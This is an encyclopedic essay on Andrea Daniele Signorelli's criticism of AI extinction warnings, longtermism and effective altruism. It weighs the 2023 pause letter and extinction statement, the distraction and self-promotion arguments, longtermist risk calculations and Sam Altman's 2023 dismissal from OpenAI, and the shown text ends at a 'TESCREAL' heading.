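# Andrea Daniele Signorelli's criticism of AI extinction warnings, longtermism and effective altruism

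## Signorelli's work and the warnings he responds to

Andrea Daniele Signorelli (born 1982) is an Italian journalist who writes about new technologies and their effects on politics and society. He criticizes the claim that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity, treating such warnings as a distraction from the damage AI already does, or as publicity for the companies that build it. He extends this criticism to the philosophical circles around Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The warnings reached a wide public in spring 2023, through an open letter in March and a one-sentence statement in May.

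Signorelli writes for general readers. His contributor profile at the architecture and design magazine Domus, *Andrea Daniele Signorelli*, lists the daily newspapers La Stampa and Domani, the Italian edition of the technology magazine Wired, and the online culture magazine Il Tascabile among his outlets. His books include *Rivoluzione artificiale* (2019; first published 2017), on AI and its consequences, *Technosapiens* (2021), on the merging of people with their devices, and the more recent *Simulacri digitali*.

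### Four terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The introductory course of Altruismo Efficace, an Italian effective-altruist group, gives the example of a human-made pandemic worse than COVID-19. The best-known AI example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica, in its review of the book, described a future in which machines gain an irrevocable strategic advantage over human beings. The term covers such an outcome even if people survive, because they could still lose any say in what happens next.

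Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways to do the most good. Its members see it as both a field of research and a community that acts on the results. *Introduction to Effective Altruism*, one of the movement's own texts, says that some charities help people 100 or even 1,000 times as much as others for the same money. The movement's connection to AI comes from its search for the world's most pressing problems. The fourth week of Altruismo Efficace's course deals with existential risks, under the title "Is it our last century?"

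Longtermism (in Italian *lungotermismo*, sometimes *lungoterminismo*) is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill bases it on the premises that future people matter, that there could be very many of them and that we can make their lives better. He considers these premises simple and not especially controversial, but thinks that taking them seriously amounts to a moral revolution. He points out, for example, that future people cannot vote, lobby or stand for office, so politicians have little incentive to think about them.

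By 2023, the word *lungotermismo* had acquired a hostile sense in Italy. In *Il problema con Elon Musk e con il lungotermismo*, Paura reviewed a critical book on Musk by the journalist Fabio Chiusi and complained that Musk's ideas were infecting public discussion of the future and might shut out other ways of thinking about it. Signorelli was therefore not the only Italian writer suspicious of longtermism, though he did not necessarily share Paura's arguments.

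The AI safety community consists of the researchers, evaluators and campaigners who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It includes the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy. Some members are effective altruists or longtermists, but the work does not require either view, because someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within a few decades has enough reason to worry for people alive today.

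### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute is a think tank that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly.

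During those months the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors to check compliance. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell real from synthetic material, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. It did not ask for a halt to AI research in general. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), published on 31 March, added that the pause would not affect products already on the market and would apply only to the very few companies able to train such models.

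Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories did not help draft it. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The number had grown to 27,565 by 5 May, and the institute's page for the letter showed 31,810 in August 2026. Some early names were false, because the letter leaked before its release date and pranksters added people who had never agreed to sign. The institute says it has since verified the names at the top of the list.

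Besides Musk, Wozniak, Bengio and Russell, the signatories include the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who is known for his scepticism about current AI. A few researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also signed, but the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Altman objected that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

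He had a point, since the institute had not defined "more powerful than GPT-4". When asked, it suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in, but gave no figure. The letter also omitted several harms that critics of AI had been documenting for years, including discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of the workers who label data. In its answers of 31 March, the institute called discrimination and bias "deeply concerning", along with misinformation, concentrated economic power, effects on labour, weapons and environmental damage. It pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons.

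Even so, "extinction warning" describes the letter poorly. The word "extinction" does not appear in it. Two of the institute's four questions to readers concern propaganda and the loss of jobs. The other two are about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and about losing control of civilisation. The letter's list of supporting research, which is alphabetical, opens with the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models. Its first two authors are the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent opponent of talk about machine takeover, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru.

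Within days, the institute also had to answer the accusation that it was feeding hype. It replied that many commercial laboratories openly aimed to build AI able to match the best humans at almost any task, that no law of nature seemed to forbid such AI, and that it might arrive sooner than many expected. But it conceded, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." Later in 2023 it joined the youth organisation Encode Justice in an open letter on AI licensing that, according to its subtitle, would address "both present harms and emerging threats". By 2025 it had gone further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely and strong public support for it. More than 134,000 people have signed that call.

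### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement. Its only demand was that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) shows that industry leaders signed this time, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and executives from Microsoft. It notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. It also lists many people who were not selling AI products. Geoffrey Hinton, who with Bengio is one of the two most cited computer scientists, had just left Google. Kersti Kaljulaid is a former president of Estonia, and other signatories study pandemics, climate change or nuclear technology. Bengio, Russell and the reinforcement-learning pioneer Andrew Barto signed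 both the statement and the March letter, while Musk and Wozniak signed only the letter.

Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, compared the two texts on the day the statement appeared. The statement left out the call for a pause and all other policy proposals. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, explained that a longer statement risks burying its main message and gives people small details to object to. He hoped the sentence would prompt further thought about policy.

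Meyer, less charitably, thought the lack of detail had helped to attract people like Altman, because the statement made the technology look powerful without committing anyone to anything that might limit the companies later. He seems right that signing committed them to little, since an executive could sign and go on to train larger models. His explanation of why people signed is much weaker. He had no evidence about Altman's motives, and the explanation does not account for Hinton or the environmentalist Bill McKibben. When Meyer asked McKibben whether the statement might draw attention away from the climate, McKibben answered that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

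The sentence also omits present harms. The center mentioned them in its press release, calling it "crucial" to address the damage people around the world already feel from AI. In the same release, Hendrycks described misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks. But far fewer people will have read the release than the sentence, and Meyer complained that the sentence drew attention to distant dangers and away from propaganda and bias.

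The two texts differ in ways that matter for any critic who treats "the warnings" as one thing. The claim that the industry was advertising itself has some initial plausibility for the May statement, which the leading companies endorsed without giving anything up. It is harder to apply to the March letter, which asked those same companies to stop their most valuable work and which their chiefs declined to sign. Some March signatories had commercial interests too. Emad Mostaque, for example, ran Stability AI, a smaller AI company. The complaint about neglected present harms also fits the May statement better, since the March letter at least mentioned propaganda and jobs.

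### What Signorelli wrote before the warnings

Signorelli had taken up the subject six years earlier in *Rivoluzione artificiale*, which Informant published in June 2017 and the Milan publisher Ledizioni reissued in April 2019. The book opens with Alan Turing's 1950 question of whether machines can think, and Signorelli answers that they cannot. He writes that one can stuff them with so much data that they are forced to find connections in it, as Facebook's software did when it suggested the names of the people in a group photograph. He finds the term "artificial intelligence" misleading because a program that learns to spot cats in pictures does not know what a cat is, and the computer that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol had no idea what it was doing.

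Signorelli takes fears of superior machines seriously. A few pages into the book, he describes programs that were learning to use memory and encrypt their own messages, and that were coming ever closer to human kinds of reasoning. He asks whether software built for single tasks could develop into something able to compete with people in every respect and perhaps surpass them. He sees the attention that "very serious scientists" give to the matter as evidence that such worries no longer belong only to science fiction. He still hedges, calling the fear that superintelligent robots might supplant their masters "more or less justified".

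These two positions are compatible, as his own Go example shows. Lee Sedol lost to a program that understood nothing, so the claim that machines do not think is little guide to how much they will be able to do or how dangerous they might become. The Future of Life Institute's case in 2023 also relied on performance, on systems "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and did not depend on whether they were conscious. Signorelli was not sceptical about progress in 2017. He thought it "only a matter of time" before digital assistants overcame their limits, and he called the hope of stopping or even slowing the "robotic revolution" vain. He was writing about automation and employment, and went on to suggest a society less centred on work, perhaps with a universal income. His remark about the "robotic revolution" did not address a pause in AI training, but it suggests that he would have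 found one hard to imagine.

The book also shows his early interest in why people exaggerate. In 1958 the New York Times reported on an "electronic brain" that would teach itself, recognise its surroundings within a year and might one day become conscious and explore other planets. This was the Perceptron, created by Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University. It filled a room, weighed five tonnes and had 400 light detectors connected to eight simulated neurons. When it was unveiled, it could tell left from right. The US Navy was funding the project, and Signorelli suggests that Rosenblatt "perhaps" made inflated promises to secure the money.

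The word "perhaps" marks this as a guess. Signorelli quotes Rosenblatt's later joke about admirers who insisted on a capital P for "perceptron", but the joke shows only that the attention irritated him, not that he had courted it for money. The anecdote also concerns promises, whereas the argument of 2023 was about dangers. Signorelli himself notes that modern neural networks work on the same basic principle as the Perceptron, with vastly more neurons and data. This is awkward for his argument, because it suggests that the newspaper was wrong by decades about the timing but much less wrong about where the technology was heading.

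In the rest of the book's plan, extinction is one concern among several. The opening chapter has a section on whether we will arrive at superintelligence, followed by one on the limits of AI. The chapter on dangers to humanity starts with existential risk, then covers biased algorithms, policing by algorithm, the race for autonomous weapons and "the collapse of reality", all in eighteen pages. A chapter on ethics, which includes the possible rights of robots, runs to twenty-eight. The order of the headings is not evidence of which danger worried him most, but in 2017 he was willing to discuss existential risk and present harms in the same chapter.

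According to its description on Barnes & Noble, *Technosapiens* (D Editore, 2021) argues that human beings are becoming more like machines, and that talk of ever more human AI misses this. The book follows this change from smartphones through augmented-reality headsets to brain-computer interfaces, which together promise a faster, more rational and more measurable humanity, and raises the question of who really gains. The description does not mention superintelligence, so it does not show whether Signorelli had changed his mind about it since 2017.

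## Do extinction warnings distract from present harms and promote the industry?

Since 2023 Signorelli has written repeatedly about exaggerated promises in technology and the damage done when people believe them. None of the texts discussed below mentions the pause letter or the extinction statement, so this section relies mostly on other critics' versions of the claims that extinction warnings distract from present harms and promote the industry. His own writing supports parts of both claims, though one passage is hard to reconcile with the claim about distraction.

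### Signorelli on hype, 2024 to 2026

Signorelli (2024), in *How the champions of Silicon Valley think*, argues that a purely technical education blinded the industry's founders to the harm their products could do. The article appeared in the magazine Maize on 28 May, almost a year after the extinction statement. The harms he names are misinformation, political polarisation and a culture that measures people by their productivity. He thinks 2016, the year of Donald Trump's election and the Brexit vote, made them hard to miss. He is most bothered that the public went on trusting the same people to repair the damage, for instance when Mark Zuckerberg proposed a new algorithm to deal with misinformation on social media.

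Signorelli comes close to the distraction claim in one sentence. He writes that experts in AI ethics had been warning about the technology's social hazards for years, but "we" ignored them and listened instead to the people who wanted to make the systems bigger and more powerful. These are different people from those who warn about extinction. The March 2023 letter had asked for a pause in that work, so on this point its signatories were closer to Signorelli than to the people he was criticising.

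Among other models, he likes Wikipedia, the social network Mastodon and the messaging service Signal, and he credits the European Union with protecting its citizens through laws on privacy, disinformation and AI. He notes that Europe accounts for only 9% of the world's investment in AI but 26% of its investment in climate technology. Signorelli takes this as a sign that Europe is less inclined to chase "the hype of the moment", which he says was first web3 or NFTs (tradable digital certificates), then the metaverse, and by 2024 generative AI. An investor might instead conclude from the same figures that Europe had missed out on AI.

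The publisher's description of Signorelli's *Simulacri digitali* (2025) generalizes the idea. It says that the story told about technology today may shape the present more than the technology does, and that this story is rigged, with marketing, storytelling and finance creating the illusion of a future that serves political, economic and speculative ends. The book's subjects include artificial intelligence, the death of the web, illusions of immortality and relationships with robots. In Megliounlibro's *Abitare il futuro tra IA, social e Media Education* (2026), the reviewer Daniela Fontana also lists longtermism, transhumanism, virtual influencers and algorithms that predict what individuals will do. She takes from the book the idea that expectations that start in the media become facts that shape everyday life.

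This thesis could extend to extinction warnings, since a frightening future can make a company look as important as a bright one does. Neither the description nor the review makes that connection, and Fontana mentions longtermism without reporting Signorelli's verdict on it. The thesis also doesn't establish how powerful a technology is, because marketing can shape the story people hear about it whether it is worthless or as powerful as the marketers say.

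His two more recent articles for the Italian site Guerre di Rete are more concrete. The first, from October 2025, is on whether the AI bubble is about to burst. Guerre di Rete's *Il riepilogo del mese* (2025) quotes him as saying that the vast sums spent on training and running language models had produced no economic results worth noting, and that nobody could say what a sustainable business model for ChatGPT would look like. He also said the hype, "not only financial", might turn out to be a colossal disappointment.

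The second, on AI in war, came out in April 2026 and deals with a present harm. It covers Maven, a military system built by the American company Palantir, as well as ChatGPT and Claude. In the passage reproduced in Guerre di Rete's *Geopolitica tecnologica* (2026), Signorelli argues that when speed matters most, humans almost get in the machine's way. A system meant to support decisions then risks making them, while officers merely sign off. He quotes a judgment that language models make this worse, because users have to inspect the data on Maven's map, whereas a generated answer is easier to get and harder to check.

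### The distraction claim

The distraction claim has three premises: attention to the dangers of AI is limited, extinction warnings take up much of it, and present harms get less as a result. Some critics add that the people issuing the warnings intend this. The claim does not depend on intent, and it is easier to defend without guessing at motives.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a critical paper from a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, describes longtermism as the view that the probability of human extinction matters more than a present-day improvement such as building a hospital. This is one reason to expect a trade-off between preventing extinction and addressing present harms, since anyone who reasons this way with a fixed budget may well build fewer hospitals. But a person can sign a warning about extinction without accepting that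 ranking, and most people who read about the warning in a newspaper have no such budget to divide.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety answered the charge when the statement came out. He wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. This seems right, since governments prepare for pandemics and regulate road safety at the same time. But it shows only that a society could attend to both kinds of danger. Whether ours fails to do so, as the critics complain, is a question for evidence.

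Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, and others read about its benefits. The researchers then compared how worried the groups were about different dangers.

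The catastrophe headlines raised participants' concern about catastrophe but did not change their concern about immediate harms like bias and misinformation, which should have fallen if the distraction claim were true of these readers. Participants were also already much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones, which suggests that the warnings had not preoccupied the public as much as critics feared.

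This is good evidence against the claim as it applies to ordinary readers, though a few headlines in a survey are much less exposure than months of coverage. A newspaper might also drop a story about a biased welfare algorithm to make room for one about extinction, and its readers would never know what they had missed. Most importantly, the evidence concerns public worry, not lawmakers' time or research money. A minister could spend the week on superintelligence instead of surveillance even if the public remained very worried about surveillance.

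The critics have more evidence on money and access. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on non-profits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The spending created a pipeline of people into AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Campaigners turned to the general public only later. In 2026 Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, still saw a "massive awareness gap with the public", and the group was paying for videos to close it. An episode it sponsored of the popular science show SciShow drew 1.8 million views.

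So the warnings were probably reaching officials and researchers well before they reached most voters, and the results from Hoes and Gilardi's participants do not show how those groups responded. Even so, the donations do not prove that the warnings took anything away from work on present harms. To show that, we would need to know what the donors would otherwise have funded. Some of the money might have gone to research on algorithmic discrimination, but much of it would more likely have gone to other causes or stayed with the donors.

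The European Union's AI Act, which Signorelli himself praises for limiting surveillance, offers little support for the claim that extinction warnings take lawmakers' time away from present harms. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021. Negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, after a year of extinction warnings, and national governments gave their final approval in May 2024. The law bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. During the same negotiations, lawmakers added duties for the most capable general-purpose models, including the assessment of "systemic risks". A defender of the distraction claim could reply, and may be right, that most of the provisions on present harms were in the draft before the warnings began, and that a legislature starting from nothing in 2023 might have chosen differently.

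The idea that the two kinds of danger compete is also doubtful for some of the harms that concern Signorelli. One present harm occurs when an officer approves a target because the software suggested it, without being able to check the reasoning. That officer is also handing a decision to a machine he or she does not understand, which is close to what the March letter meant by losing control. A rule requiring that a human be able to verify the output would address both dangers. Other harms, such as low pay for the workers who label data, overlap less. Raising that pay would not help prevent a catastrophe, and such harms are the most likely to be neglected if officials do have to choose.

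### The self-promotion claim

Critics make two versions of the claim that extinction warnings promote the industry. The first is that the warnings are advertising, because a product that might end the world must be extraordinarily powerful, so customers and investors should want it. The second is that the warnings help companies influence regulation, either by bringing in costly rules that smaller rivals cannot meet or by giving company executives access to the officials who write the rules.

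Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* accuses Altman of using extinction warnings as advertising, which it calls "apocalyptic AI marketing". It criticizes him less harshly than it does campaigners such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, a critic of social media who told an audience in March 2023 that AI could wipe out humanity. It argues that Altman at least has products to sell, whereas the campaigners sell panic itself and make their living from it.

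Altman promotes his company with large claims about the future. AlgorithmWatch quotes his statement that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human abilities across the board) and says he suggested it could arrive in 2025. But that promise makes the product sound powerful without mentioning extinction, so a company that wants to advertise its AI has no obvious need to warn that it might kill people.

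By 2026 OpenAI was treating such talk as a problem. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint — AI doomsday projections* (2026) names Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, among the industry insiders who blamed "doomers" for incendiary rhetoric. Claims Journal reported in November 2026 that non-profits including Public Citizen had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

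If the warnings were advertising, they were risky advertising. But people sometimes choose publicity that later hurts them, and the executives who signed the statement in 2023 may not have foreseen the lawsuit that came more than three years later.

The claim about regulation is better documented. In June 2023, three weeks after Altman signed the extinction statement, the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. In a September 2022 paper that Perrigo obtained from the European Commission, the company argued that its general-purpose systems should not count as "high risk" in themselves, a label that would have brought strict duties on transparency and human oversight. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 no longer suggested that such systems were inherently high risk. Perrigo's documents do not show that OpenAI caused the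 change, and Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties.

In a second case, Politico published a confidential bill in October 2026 that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of this last provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

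In both cases a company that warned about grave dangers worked for milder rules than others wanted. That justifies considerable suspicion about what AI companies ask of legislators. It is weaker support for the self-promotion claim, which is about what the warnings themselves achieve. In its 2022 paper, OpenAI told European officials that the technology was less risky than they thought, and did not use fear of extinction to obtain anything. The Anthropic case fits the claim better, because the draft bill's test for blocking a model was about catastrophe. But the people who attacked that bill were safety advocates, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings and the industry are a single campaign.

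The extinction statement would also have been an odd lobbying document. Columbia Journalism Review explained that the signatories kept it short because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Many of them also had no AI products to sell. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists executives such as Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Igor Babuschkin of xAI, but also the US congressman Ted Lieu, Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor at Stanford, and Yi Zeng, who directs a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Geoffrey Hinton is even harder for the critics to explain, since he had left Google, Fortune (2023) reported, so that he could talk about the risks more openly.

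The fear is also much older than the companies. OpenAI was founded in 2015, but Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. This history shows that the industry did not invent the fear, though companies could still have been exploiting it in 2023.

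Techdirt's argument about campaigners shows how the claim fails when taken too far. If executives who warn about AI are dismissed as selling AI, and campaigners as selling the warning, almost nobody's warning could count. The same standard would disqualify journalists who sell books about hype, which would be just as unfair.

A speaker's interest matters when we have only their word to go on. If Altman says that an unreleased model frightens him but shows nobody the evidence, it is sensible to discount what he says. But the case for extinction risk consists mostly of arguments and experiments that other people can check, and who profits doesn't affect whether they are sound. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in telling the EU that its systems were not high risk. Anyone who dismisses the company's warnings because of its interests therefore has to dismiss its reassurances too, and is left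 with no information about the danger from either.

### Hype and capability

Another argument that the warnings are marketing is that the technology is much less powerful than they imply. Signorelli leans toward this view in his remark about "the hype of the moment", which groups generative AI with NFTs and the metaverse. He wrote it in May 2024, and as a judgment about the technology it has aged badly.

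Unlike NFTs, AI has produced advanced work in mathematics and physics. In October 2026, an AI from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A computer checked the proof. That same autumn, Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval* (2026). The model got 49 of the final answers right, on problems that would typically take a world expert about a day or less.

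Signorelli was not alone in his doubts. L'Indipendente's *Numerose figure pubbliche chiedono di bandire la superintelligenza artificiale* (2025), a news report on the call to ban superintelligence, described "a certain degree of alarmism" in the appeal. It said that neither human-level AI nor superintelligence appeared to be within reach of research. The article was published in October 2025, a year before these results. They do not show that either has arrived, but it is now hard to maintain that human-level AI, at least, is out of reach.

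His October 2025 bubble article should be judged separately, because the passage that Guerre di Rete quotes is mainly about money. A technology can be as capable as its makers promised and still ruin its investors, as railways did in the nineteenth century. The Bank of England raised a similar concern that month, warning that share prices looked "stretched", particularly those of technology companies focused on AI.

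None of this proves that AI might cause human extinction. A system that can refute a famous hypothesis has shown that it can reason about mathematics. Extinction would also require AI systems to act against human interests, or people to use them that way, with the means to do enormous damage and nobody able to stop them in time. Mathematical results are little evidence for or against any of those conditions. They only remove one reason for dismissing the warnings, the belief that AI is too weak to be dangerous.

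Signorelli's article on war, written two years after the remark about hype, does not depend on that reason. It is about armed forces that already use language models and officers who may end up approving whatever the models recommend.

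## Longtermism, effective altruism and the circles around OpenAI

On 24 March 2023 the magazine Il Tascabile published an article by Signorelli whose title translates as "What longtermism is, the new fanatical utopia of Silicon Valley". He called longtermism a "millenarian sect", a phrase Paura quoted a few weeks later in his review of Fabio Chiusi's book on Musk. The title and the phrase show Signorelli's disapproval but not his reasons, and they mention no target more specific than Silicon Valley. The arguments below therefore come from longtermists and other critics, and he may not share them.

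The article appeared two days after the date on the pause letter and five days before the letter made the news, so Signorelli was probably not responding to it. It came eight months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, a dismissal that many journalists took as proof that effective altruists were fighting for control of the company.

### The charge of millenarianism

A millenarian sect expects the present world to end soon and a perfect one to replace it. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who is now a fierce critic of longtermism, describes the related doctrine of singularitarianism in similar terms. Torres told Tribune in 2025 that singularitarians expect superintelligence either to make us immortal, rich and free of suffering or to escape our control and perhaps destroy us.

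People do hold the belief in a way that resembles religion, but that doesn't determine whether it is true, just as someone who awaits an epidemic with religious fervour can still be right that it is coming.

Paura disliked Musk's vision of the future, but he feared that critics would end up treating all talk of the long term as sectarian. He cited an Oxford commission that in 2013 called for institutions to pay more attention to future generations. Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, chaired it, and the economist Amartya Sen was a member. Italy has amended its constitution to protect the interests of future generations. Paura also recalled that people had dismissed Bill Gates's efforts to prevent a pandemic as alarmism. These are good reasons not to call concern for the distant future sectarian in itself, though they do little to defend the billionaires who have adopted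 it.

It is unclear whether Signorelli would call the AI safety community a "sect", or whether he distinguishes its researchers from company executives. His respectful comments in 2017 about worried scientists and his 2024 complaint about the people building ever larger systems do not answer either question.

### The longtermist argument

MacAskill's premise that future people matter is hard to deny. If I leave broken glass on a path, it is no less bad for a child to step on it in a hundred years than tomorrow. There may also be very many future people, because humanity could survive far longer than it has so far.

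Most of the dispute is about whether we can predictably affect future people's lives. The Italian journalist Irene Doda argues that we cannot in *L'utopia dei miliardari* (2024), a short book against longtermism. According to Irene Lupo's thesis for the University of Padua, Doda objects that unforeseen events multiply over millions of years and that donors will never get feedback from the future. This objection is strong against detailed plans for the year 10,000 but weaker against preventing extinction, since we do not need to forecast anything about later centuries to know that nobody will live in them if everyone dies in this one.

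Nick Bostrom put numbers on the argument in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten million billion. Now suppose that some project lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸. The expected number of lives saved is the product of the two:

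10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

By this calculation, a change in risk too small for anyone to notice is worth a hundred million lives. Nearly all of these are the lives of future people. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the same reduction saves 80 lives in expectation.

### Tiny probabilities and present people

Torres's article *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021) works through one such calculation, using Bostrom's estimate that 10²³ people could exist if we colonized our neighbourhood of galaxies. Helping 0.00000000001 percent of them would mean helping ten billion people, ten times as many as the billion we could instead lift out of extreme poverty today. Torres concludes that longtermists would choose to help the ten billion future people rather than today's poor.

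In this example the help to future people is certain, so the example tests only whether they should count as much as we do. The more serious problem with Bostrom's version is that nobody can measure a change in extinction risk as small as 10⁻⁸. If the true figure is 10⁻¹², the benefit falls from a hundred million lives to ten thousand, and if the project backfires there is no benefit. Anyone who can invent a large enough future can justify almost any project, however small its chance of success, and people who are poor now will lose every time. I think this objection succeeds against anyone who would act on this calculation alone.

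Critics of longtermism also object to how it ranks disasters. A catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million survivors who could rebuild, whereas one that killed everybody would also prevent all future lives. Paura inferred from MacAskill's book that preventing the second must always come first, which would seem to put asteroids ahead of climate change. But he acknowledged that the ranking is less clear-cut. MacAskill writes at length about the benefits of decarbonization. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), puts the chance of an extinction-level impact this century at 1 in 150 million and the existential risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000, so by his figures climate change is a much greater threat.

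Ord puts the risk from AI that does not share human values at 1 in 10. If that is anywhere near right, the objection about tiny probabilities no longer applies. A one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone within the lifetimes of most people now alive amounts to 800 million expected deaths among eight billion people, without counting anyone unborn. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would prevent 80 million of those expected deaths.

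This is a simplification, because Ord's figure covers the whole century and includes disasters that people survive. The figure is also his considered judgment rather than a measured frequency, and other researchers give much lower numbers. But even at 1 in 100, the expected deaths would be comparable to those of the Second World War. A critic who wants to dismiss extinction warnings therefore has to argue that the risk is very small or that we can't reduce it, not just that longtermism has absurd consequences.

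### Altman's dismissal

Effective altruists had links to OpenAI before 2023. In 2017 the movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, awarded OpenAI $30 million, and the funder's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky had left by 17 November 2023, when four of the six directors dismissed Altman.

Two of those four had clear ties to the movement. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, had worked at Open Philanthropy. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had served on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of the movement's organizations. They could not have removed Altman without the other two, who had no comparable ties: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

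The board cited a lack of "consistent candor", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*. The board did not mention extinction. In May 2024 Toner gave examples, saying that Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures.

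By then a law firm had reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, the firm blamed a breakdown of trust and found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. The summary deserves some caution because OpenAI did not publish the full review and Altman was running the company again when the summary came out. Still, it agrees with what the board had said at the time of the dismissal.

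OpenAI rehired Altman within a week of firing him, as Rullo (2024) recounts in *(Open)Ai saga*. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed their letter. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board.

Many journalists explained this as a clash of philosophies. Prospect described "doomers" on the board and a debate between two schools of thought about the dangers of AI. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* reports the popular version, in which effective altruists wanted to slow down and accelerationists wanted to go as fast as possible. Effective accelerationism, named in mockery of effective altruism, opposes most restraints on AI.

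Jeff John Roberts (2023) made a different comparison in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*. He wrote that "the very same thing" had happened a year earlier to another start-up founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The parallel is poor because FTX went bankrupt after its founder misused customers' money, whereas OpenAI lost its chief executive for five days and kept growing.

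Fortune (2024) went further and called FTX and OpenAI two of the movement's "corporate champions". This fits Bankman-Fried, who had funded longtermist projects on a large scale, but hardly fits Altman. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2023 that Altman had called effective altruism an "incredibly flawed movement".

The episode is therefore weak evidence for a single ideology around OpenAI. Directors close to effective altruism helped remove Altman, a chief executive who disliked the movement, and almost all the staff sided with him. The evidence also does not establish the simpler account of altruists against accelerationists, because the directors complained about Altman's honesty and he had signed the extinction statement six months earlier. Effective altruism had real influence at OpenAI through money and two board seats, but not enough to win the dispute.

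### TESCREAL

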